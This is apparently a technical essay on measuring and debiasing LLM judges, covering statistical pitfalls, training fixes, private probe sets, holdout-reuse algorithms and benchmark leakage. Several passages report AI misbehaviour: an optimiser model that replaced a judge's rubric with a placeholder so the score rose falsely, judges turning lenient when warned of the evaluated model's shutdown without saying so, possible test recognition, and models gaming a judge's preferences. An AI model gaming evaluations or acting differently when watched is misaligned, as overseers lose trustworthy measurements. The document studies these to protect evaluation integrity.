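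The number of exact matches does not establish this. The six prompts averaged 46%, and a single result on 54 directories has a standard error of 6.8 points. If all six were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the highest score would still average about 52%, which is what round 6 scored. A paired comparison is also inconclusive. Round 6 had five more matches than round 5, and even if it kept all of round 5's matches, five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06. The lower average error also suggests an improvement and may be stronger evidence, but the paper gives no measure of its uncertainty.

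Another result looks more like overfitting. A prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human scores on 80% of them, but on all 54 directories it matched only 51.9%. The 15 appear to be part of the 54, in which case the prompt matched 12 of the 15 it was tuned on and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (The paper gives the size of the tuning set as ten in one place.)

Part of that gap may come from how the directories were labelled. Senior engineers scored 15 of them, and a language model adjusted to match the engineers' scores labelled the other 39. The prompt may have done worse on those 39 because their labels came from a model. Separating the two explanations would require human scores for more directories.

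In an early prototype of the loop, the score improved although the judge had stopped working. A second language model, used to improve the prompt, replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been. The program selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human check caught the mistake.

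### Why large test sets hold up better

Reusing a test set does not always do this much harm. Recht and colleagues (2019) and Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little adaptive overfitting on large test sets that many people had used repeatedly.

The size of the test set explains a good part of the difference. On 10,000 items, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.4 points. The lowest of 1,000 independent values lies 3.2 standard errors below the average, so the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good systems would look only about 1.3 points better than it is. On 50 probes, choosing among 20 prompts can exaggerate the result several times as much. Similar systems also tend to fail on the same items, which reduces this exaggeration on sets of any size.

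The probes of one bias type also usually share a construction, such as a padded copy of the same answer, so a single instruction can change the verdict on all of them, however many there are. It is hard to think of an instruction that would do the same for a broad test of many different skills.

### Naming the bias in the prompt

The simplest instruction of this kind tells the judge which bias to avoid. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this instruction on three judges and seven bias types, with 500 items per type. The table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to accuracy on the biased items. For position bias, it shows the change in consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places.

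| Bias named in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Position | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Majority opinion | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 |
| Emotional tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Authority | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The warning helped in 13 of the 21 cases and hurt in seven. All of the losses and several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the gains on authority bias are much too large for chance to explain.

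But in the authority probes, a model added invented citations and scholarly language to every wrong answer and left the right answers plain, so a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting any answer with a citation. Without the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of them, and the final accuracy implies that it turned only about three right verdicts wrong. Distrusting citations always favors the right answer on these items, so the small number of new errors doesn't show that the warning would do as little harm in ordinary use, where many good answers cite real sources.

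In the main results, the better answer never has the citations, so they can't show whether the warning made the judge fairer or biased it against citations. Running the probes with the citations on the better answer would distinguish the two.

In Yin and colleagues' other method, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for a named bias, and then decides again. This improved 20 of the 21 results, by up to 15 points. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 two less specific instructions to find out whether the judge needs to know which bias is being tested.

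| Gain from reviewing the verdict, in points | Told the bias type | Told about all seven types | Told only to look for "any systematic bias" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +4.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Authority | +5.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Position | +5.2 | +2.8 | +5.8 |
| Emotional tone | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that a general review works nearly as well as a specific one, which is true for position and emotional tone. For length and authority, most of the benefit disappeared unless the instruction at least described the bias. A judge may therefore improve much more on the bias types its developers have listed than on one nobody has thought of, and a profile that covers only the listed types would not show the difference.

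### Training on one kind of probe

Developers can also train a model on examples of bias. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), on about 1,670 examples with written reasoning. The RBD checks a judge's verdict for signs of four types of bias and prompts the judge to reconsider if it finds any.

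A model can easily learn the wrong lesson from the length examples, because the shorter answer was always right. The right answer was only the final number of a maths solution, about two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the wrong answer was a full solution of about 139 tokens.

Yang and colleagues were aware of the danger and trained a second detector on yes-or-no labels without the written reasoning. It did well on the original test set. They then gave it new items in which the longer answer was always right, and its accuracy fell to zero. The detector trained on written reasoning still worked on these items. An evaluator using only the original test set would have had no reason to reject the detector trained on labels alone.

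The full detector also did better on its own kind of data than on other data. The next table gives the average gain in accuracy across eight judges, in percentage points, for two sizes of the detector, RBD-8B (8 billion parameters) and RBD-14B (14 billion). The right-hand columns use versions of two outside benchmarks, LLMBar and JudgeBench.

| Bias type | Own data, RBD-8B | LLMBar, RBD-8B | JudgeBench, RBD-8B | LLMBar, RBD-14B | JudgeBench, RBD-14B |
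|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +37.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +11.1 | +6.8 |
| Majority opinion | +9.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 | +7.1 | +4.6 |

Some of the drop on length is unsurprising because the judges made fewer errors for the detector to correct. Without it, they were right on 54% of the original length items and about 70% of those from the outside benchmarks. But the larger detector raised accuracy on LLMBar by 11 points, so the smaller one missed some errors that could be corrected.

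Yin and colleagues later tried RBD-8B with their three newer judges. On the three bias types missing from its training data, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. The losses were at most 2.6 points, and on authority bias it helped all three judges, so this is only moderate evidence against transfer to new bias types.

The detector did worse on position bias, even though its training data did include that type. In the original study, it had improved the consistency of all eight judges, by 7.2 points on average. It lowered the consistency of all three newer judges, and Gemma 4's fell from 84% to 60%. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Yang and colleagues counted a verdict as consistent only if it was also correct, but that difference can't explain a fall within the newer study. A detector that helps current judges may therefore harm later ones.

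### Training on all twelve bias types

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one often had one of the 12 features in JudgeBiasBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of correct verdicts that become wrong, from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the bias examples lowered it only to 20.7%.

The judge had not just memorised the test, because the training and test items came from different collections and different models made the changes to each. But both sets covered the same 12 bias types, so the experiment did not test whether the training would carry over to a type it had left out.

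A comparison with an older method gives a hint. OffsetBias adds training examples in which a wrong answer has attractive surface features, but it does not target these 12 types one by one. Zhou and colleagues used it to train a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with the same training objective each time:

| Training data | Bias Sensitivity Rate |
|---|---|
| No bias examples | 33.3% |
| OffsetBias examples | 29.6% |
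| Examples of the 12 tested types | 14.4% |

General examples of bias helped a little, and examples of the tested types helped much more. Differences in the amount and quality of the examples may explain some of the gap, but the result is consistent with this kind of training transferring poorly to bias types it does not cover.

The low rates may also hide a new bias in the opposite direction. Before training, the Qwen judge was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and 61.4% of the altered ones, as expected if the alterations mislead it. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but 77.4% of the altered ones. The feature meant to mislead the judge now seems to help it choose correctly, perhaps because it has learned that the answer with the feature is usually the worse one.

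The number of changed verdicts supports this reading. Before training, the alterations changed about 29% of the judge's verdicts, mostly from right to wrong. The published rates imply that after training the alterations still changed about 21%, but mostly from wrong to right. The Bias Sensitivity Rate excludes changes from wrong to right, so it fell by 60% while the total number of changed verdicts fell by less than a third.

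If the judge now marks down formatting or confident wording in general, it will underrate some good answers. On four general benchmarks for judges, it scored only 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the version trained without bias examples. When training used as many bias examples as ordinary ones, the measured bias was no lower, at 11.9%. Agreement with the reference verdicts on one of those benchmarks also fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, a drop that the bias probes alone would not have revealed.

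### Judges that recognise a probe

A judge may recognize a probe as a test even if it has never seen it, because many probes have an unusual form. Real users rarely submit the same answer twice, put "I am a woman" in front of a calculation, or paste a rephrased list above the original.

As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B rated identical answers a tie but nearly always chose an answer by its position when the wording differed. A judge can respond to the form of the answers in this way without detecting that it is being tested.

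The same brief search found no study that tests whether judges go further and grade more carefully when they suspect a test. The closest evidence comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which judges became more lenient when the prompt warned that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or shut down. In the worst case, they flagged unsafe content 9.8 percentage points less often, a relative drop of 30%, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%.

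The study covers 18,240 verdicts from three judges, and the judges' written reasoning never mentioned the consequences. If recognising a probe affects verdicts in a similar way, reading a judge's explanations will probably not reveal the effect.

The consequences were stated openly in this experiment, so it does not show that a judge can recognize a bias probe on its own. But in Yin and colleagues' study, warnings that just named the bias raised accuracy by up to 24 points. A judge that could infer the bias from the form of a probe might improve by a similar amount, but only on probes.

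### Models that learn what the judge rewards

The evaluated models can also adapt to the judge. In one system Wahi describes, an automatic optimiser raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by fitting the answers to the judge's preferences, with no real gain in accuracy.

Here the bias profile can remain correct because the judge has not changed, but the same bias now does more harm. Suppose a judge has a signed length bias of +0.30 on equally good answers. If two models each write the longer answer half the time, the bias favours neither. If one model learns to write the longer answer every time, its win rate rises by 15 points, even though the judge's length score is still +0.30.

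A calibration from human labels can also go out of date, because the judge will accept wrong answers written to suit it more often than it accepted earlier wrong answers.

Keeping the probes private does not stop a model from learning the judge's preferences, because it can learn them from the judge's verdicts. The evaluator can detect this only by having people grade a sample of the model's current answers.

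## Keeping a probe set private and useful

A private set can still prevent two of these problems: training on the probes and tuning a judge against them. To do so, the evaluator has to hide the text and control who sees the results and how often.

### Splitting by seed

Before making any probes, the evaluator splits the seed items into three parts: one for the development probes, one for the held-out probes, and a reserve that stays unopened until the held-out probes are no longer useful.

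All the variants of one seed have to go into the same part. Suppose each seed has ten variants and the evaluator assigns each variant to one of two halves at random. Only about one seed in 512 would have all ten variants in the same half. Nearly every held-out probe would then have a close relative among the development probes, so a prompt tuned on the development probes would probably do well on the held-out ones too.

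One instruction can also change the judge's verdict on every probe built the same way, so at least one way of padding answers should appear only in the held-out probes and the reserve.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 seeds and makes one probe from each seed for each of 12 bias types. The last column assumes that 20% of probes are directional and applies a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests.

| Part | Seeds | Probes for all 12 types | 95% interval at a flip rate of 20% | Smallest detectable signed bias |
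|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 100 | 1,200 | ±7.8 points | 0.16 |
| Held-out | 200 | 2,400 | ±5.5 points | 0.12 |
| Reserve | 200 | 2,400 | ±5.5 points | 0.12 |
| No split | 500 | 6,000 | ±3.5 points | 0.07 |

The split therefore widens the interval for each bias type by more than half. With 100 seeds, the same proportions would leave 40 held-out probes per type and an interval of ±12 points, which is too wide for most purposes. It would be better to skip the reserve, use 30 seeds for development and 70 for the held-out set (±9.4 points), and write new probes later.

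### Rules for access

Arawjo observes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it. He considers it cheating even to look over a few disagreements with the human labels and adjust the prompt. After such tuning, the judge fits those items unusually well, so a PPI correction based on them underestimates its errors on other items.

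The evaluator should fix the metrics and thresholds before the first held-out run, as with the margin of an equivalence test. Developers should submit a judge only when they have finished tuning it, and the evaluator should log every held-out run, including those of abandoned versions. If the developers change the judge because of a held-out result, the probes are no longer strictly held out for the next version. A few such changes may be tolerable, as calculated below. After that, the held-out probes become development probes and the reserve replaces them. If a developer reads a held-out probe, that probe and all others from the same seed should move to the development set immediately.

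Opening the reserve also gives a rough check for overfitting, since an overfitted judge should do worse on the new probes. But with 200 probes in each set and a flip rate of 20%, the difference between the two sets' flip rates has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 11 points for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time.

### How scores reveal a hidden set

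*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only the reported scores. Suppose a private set contains 200 pairs of answers, with the better answer in a random slot in each pair. A dishonest developer submits 100 fake judges, each picking answers by its own fixed but arbitrary rule, such as a calculation on the letters in the prompt. The evaluator reports only each judge's accuracy.

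The fake judges are right about half the time. The developer keeps the 50 or so that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote into a final judge. Each of these did better than chance on the private pairs, by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final judge will be right on about 65% of the private pairs and 50% of any others, even though the developer has never read any of the private pairs.

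An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes unrelated to it. The analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out records was over 63%, though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new records. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out records both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

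### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For a judge's flip rate, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a version of the judge, and the program measures its flip rate on the development probes and on the held-out probes.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development rate. It adds random noise to the threshold, so that the developer cannot work out exactly where the held-out rate lies.
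3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate plus some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

From most answers, the developer therefore learns only that the development result is roughly right. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every answer is within a chosen distance of the true rate until the budget runs out. This holds even if the developer designs each version after seeing all the earlier answers. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few versions overfit.

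The theorem's guarantee requires too many probes to be practical for a bias profile. Suppose the evaluator wants answers within 10 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability, for 20 versions and a budget of five. The theorem then requires about 5.7 million held-out probes. If the developers had written all 20 versions in advance, a standard bound would have required only 334 probes for the same margin.

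The proof is very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their own simulation than it requires. Thresholdout still prevented overfitting in that simulation, with a threshold of 4 percentage points and 10,000 held-out records. But with 200 development probes, 200 held-out probes and a true flip rate of 20%, the flip rates measured on the two sets differ by more than 4 percentage points about a third of the time through sampling error alone. Similar versions of a judge share much of this error, so an unlucky split could use up the budget on the first five versions without any overfitting.

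### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best result so far has to be accurate. The algorithm stores the lowest error rate it has reported. If a new submission beats that rate by more than a fixed step, it reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A developer therefore learns nothing from small changes in the score, which are mostly luck, and the attack with fake judges becomes much less effective.

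The guarantee concerns the gap between the reported rate and the true rate of the best submission so far. For n probes, t submissions and a step of η, the probability that this gap exceeds ε + η is at most:

exp(−2ε²n + (1 ÷ η + 2) × ln(4t ÷ η) + 1)

With 200 probes and ten submissions, the best choice of step gives a 95% guarantee of ±51 points, which is useless for a rate between 0% and 100%. A guarantee of ±10 points would take about 26,000 probes.

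Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step to choose, which reports a new rate only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference. If two judges differ on 40 of 200 probes, the new judge must beat the old one by at least seven probes. The test is easy to apply to a small set, but Blum and Hardt call it heuristic because it does not account for the number of submissions or the way developers choose them.

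They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The rankings barely changed, and there had been little overfitting to begin with. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong, while the Ladder stayed within the error expected from picking the best of many random submissions.

That remaining error can be large on a small set. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can avoid it entirely, even when the submissions are fixed in advance. The developer can also get more feedback by submitting from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items sufficient to control the Ladder's error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

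The Ladder is a poor fit for a bias profile. It tracks a single score, so 12 bias types would need 12 separate Ladders, and it gives no estimate for a judge that does worse than an earlier one.

### Pass or fail

A simpler argument from Dwork and colleagues gives usable figures for a few hundred probes. If developers learn only whether each judge passed, their second judge can depend on the held-out probes in just two ways, one for each possible result. Their third can take four forms and their fourth eight. Four submissions can therefore lead to only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different judges, and the evaluator can treat all 15 as if the developers had written them in advance. The 95% guarantee is:

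margin = √(ln(2 × possible judges ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × probes))

| What developers learn from 200 held-out probes | Possible judges | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| One submission, no second attempt | 1 | ±9.6 points |
| Up to four, pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 4 | ±11.3 points |
| Four, pass or fail | 15 | ±12.6 points |
| Four, with the exact number of flips each time | about 8.2 million | ±22.1 points |

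Stopping at the first pass helps because developers who are still submitting have seen only failures, so there is only one possible history before each attempt. Covering all 12 bias types at once widens that row's margin to ±13.7 points.

These are worst-case guarantees for any flip rate and any strategy, so they are wider than ordinary intervals. Even for a single judge, the margin is ±9.6 points, compared with ±5.5 points for the ordinary interval at a flip rate of 20%. But the guarantees show how much the form of the feedback matters. A sensible rule is to give one pass or fail for the whole profile, allow three or four attempts, and release the detailed figures only once the probes are retired.

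### Probes in a provider's logs

Testing a judge through a provider's interface sends the provider every probe in the set. Position probes are especially easy to spot in the logs, because the same pair arrives twice with the answers swapped. Keeping the solution secret preserves some of the value of a hidden maths problem, but a probe that pairs an answer with a padded copy has no such protection, because anyone who recognises the padding knows that the right verdict is a tie.

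A provider that agrees not to train on customers' prompts may still store them for a while. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider promises not to keep them, but the evaluator usually cannot verify this. Terms can also differ between a provider's services and change over time, so the evaluator should save the terms that applied on the day of each test.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI systems, requires zero-retention agreements from every provider it tests. It still calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private" because they leave its control. It keeps a separate private set for its competition. The 2025 contest rules banned internet access for systems tested on that set, which excluded any model that runs only on a provider's servers.

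eWeek reports that ARC-AGI-2, the version from 2025, has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, calibrated so that scores are comparable. In principle, a much higher score on the semi-private set than on the private one would suggest a leak. But the ban on internet access prevents this comparison for exactly the models whose providers have received the semi-private tasks. Even where it is possible, a system that truly scores 50% on both sets would often show a gap of several points by chance.

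During the 2025 contest, the public standings used the semi-private set and the final ranking used the private one. Entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so they could not adjust their solutions in response. For commercial models, ARC Prize treats a score as verified only if it ran the test itself, since scores reported by others may come from different prompts or tasks.

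AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also separates practice prompts from the hidden prompts of its official test. The same arrangement would suit a bias profile, with the development probes serving as the practice prompts.

If the judge's weights are public, the evaluator can run it on a local machine without sending the probes to anyone. To do the same with a closed model, the evaluator would need the provider to hand over the weights or give access to a sealed system, and few evaluators can negotiate either. A trusted third party can keep the probes from the team that writes the judge's prompt, but if it tests through the provider's interface, the provider still receives them.

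### New probes

Any set that goes through an interface will eventually need replacing. The easiest way to do this is to apply the old templates to new seeds. This removes memorised items, but a judge that has learned to recognise the template will still do well.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new bias types. The method starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add one of the biases, and the judge picks an answer and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, it explains its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in that explanation. The teacher then adds each candidate bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than before, the candidate joins the list, and the next round begins.

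After up to four rounds, the method had found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word.

Many of these biases may not be real, because a candidate passes if the error rate rises at all, and one with no effect would pass almost half the time. The largest number, 48, came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was wrong on 48.6% of the original items, close to guessing. Its error rate rose by an average of 4.5 points across the 48 biases. If rewriting the answers had changed half of its verdicts at random, the candidates that passed by luck would show an average rise of about 2.3 points.

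Some of the new biases may also just be length bias. On RewardBench pairs, the added biases raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% when the rewritten answers were cut to about their original length. A Mistral judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, but only to 36.1% with the shortened answers. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because the rates stayed slightly above the originals, but most of the increase disappeared. Cutting an answer can also remove the biased text or leave the answer visibly incomplete, so the test does not show how much of the effect was due to length.

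The method is still useful for finding candidate biases. An evaluator can search for them with development seeds, then test each one on fresh seeds, correcting for multiple tests. The comparison should include answers that the teacher rewrote without adding a bias, since a strong writer can make a wrong answer more convincing in many other ways. The evaluator can also run the search on an open model, which keeps the new probes from the final judge's provider. Lai and colleagues found ten biases in Qwen2.5-1.5B that also misled several larger commercial judges.

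They used those ten to build JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten variants of each of 620 items, kept the 1,341 variants that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both orders, and removed 163 after human checks. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178. This figure is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o errs in ordinary use, because the set contains only items that Qwen3-32B had already got wrong. For the same reason, an evaluator should not read error rates on such a set as a bias profile.

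### Anchor probes

New probes may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose last year's judge flipped on 20% of the old probes and would flip on 26% of the new ones. If this year's judge flips on 18% of the new probes, it has improved by 8 points on them, but comparing its 18% with last year's 20% shows an improvement of only 2 points.

The best check is to run both judges on the new set, but this is not always possible because providers withdraw old models. The evaluator should therefore carry over some old probes as anchors and compare the new judge's verdicts on them with the old judge's saved verdicts. As calculated earlier, about 100 to 200 anchors per bias type are enough to detect a drop in the flip rate from 20% to 10%.

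Anchors are also the most exposed probes in the set. If the new judge does better than the old one on the anchors but no better on fresh probes of similar difficulty, the anchors have probably leaked or the developers have tuned on them. Replacing part of the anchor set in each edition, for example by dropping each probe after two editions, limits the damage.

### Errors that outsiders cannot find

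Keeping test items private also makes their errors harder to find. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems that experts wrote and checked, and nearly all of the problems are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the full review in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors because only a dozen problems are public.

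A bias probe is easier to check than a research-level maths problem, but a faulty one can make an unbiased judge look biased. If the longer answer really is better on 10% of the length probes, a judge with no length bias will pick it on those probes and call a tie on the rest, giving a signed bias score of +0.10. Anyone who could read the probes might notice the fault, as Ballı did with the truncated Turkish answers.

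Outsiders also need to know who can see the hidden items. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has access to their statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it was to receive only the statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admits that it should have told them more. On the discussion page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI adds that a verbal agreement barred the use of the problems in training. Outsiders cannot check such an agreement, but they can take it into account once it is public. Publishing a list of everyone with access reveals nothing about the probes.

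Four other measures let outsiders check part of a hidden set:

| Measure | What outsiders can check | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Published examples | The form and typical quality of the probes | Whether the hidden probes are as good |
| Published hash | That nobody altered the set after a given date | Whether the probes were sound to begin with |
| Independent audit | A rough limit on the share of faulty probes | The auditor's own judgement |
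| Delayed release | Every probe and every verdict | Anything about the set still in use |

Examples are good evidence only if the evaluator picks them at random. Even then, if 5% of the probes in a set are faulty, 12 random examples would include no faulty probes 54% of the time. An auditor who reads 60 random probes under a confidentiality agreement and finds no faults can be fairly sure that the fault rate is below 5%.

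A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code. The evaluator publishes the hash of the probe file before the first test. When the evaluator later retires the probes and releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the probes are the originals. Probes from simple templates are easy to guess, so the evaluator should add a secret random string to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, an outsider could test guesses against the published hash.

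Delayed release is the only one of the four that opens the whole set to inspection, but it comes too late for anyone who relied on a faulty profile before then. An audit before first use can catch common faults in time. The two work well together, with the hash linking the probes the auditor saw to those the evaluator later releases. If the released probes contain errors, the evaluator should correct the old profile and keep the original version available, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.
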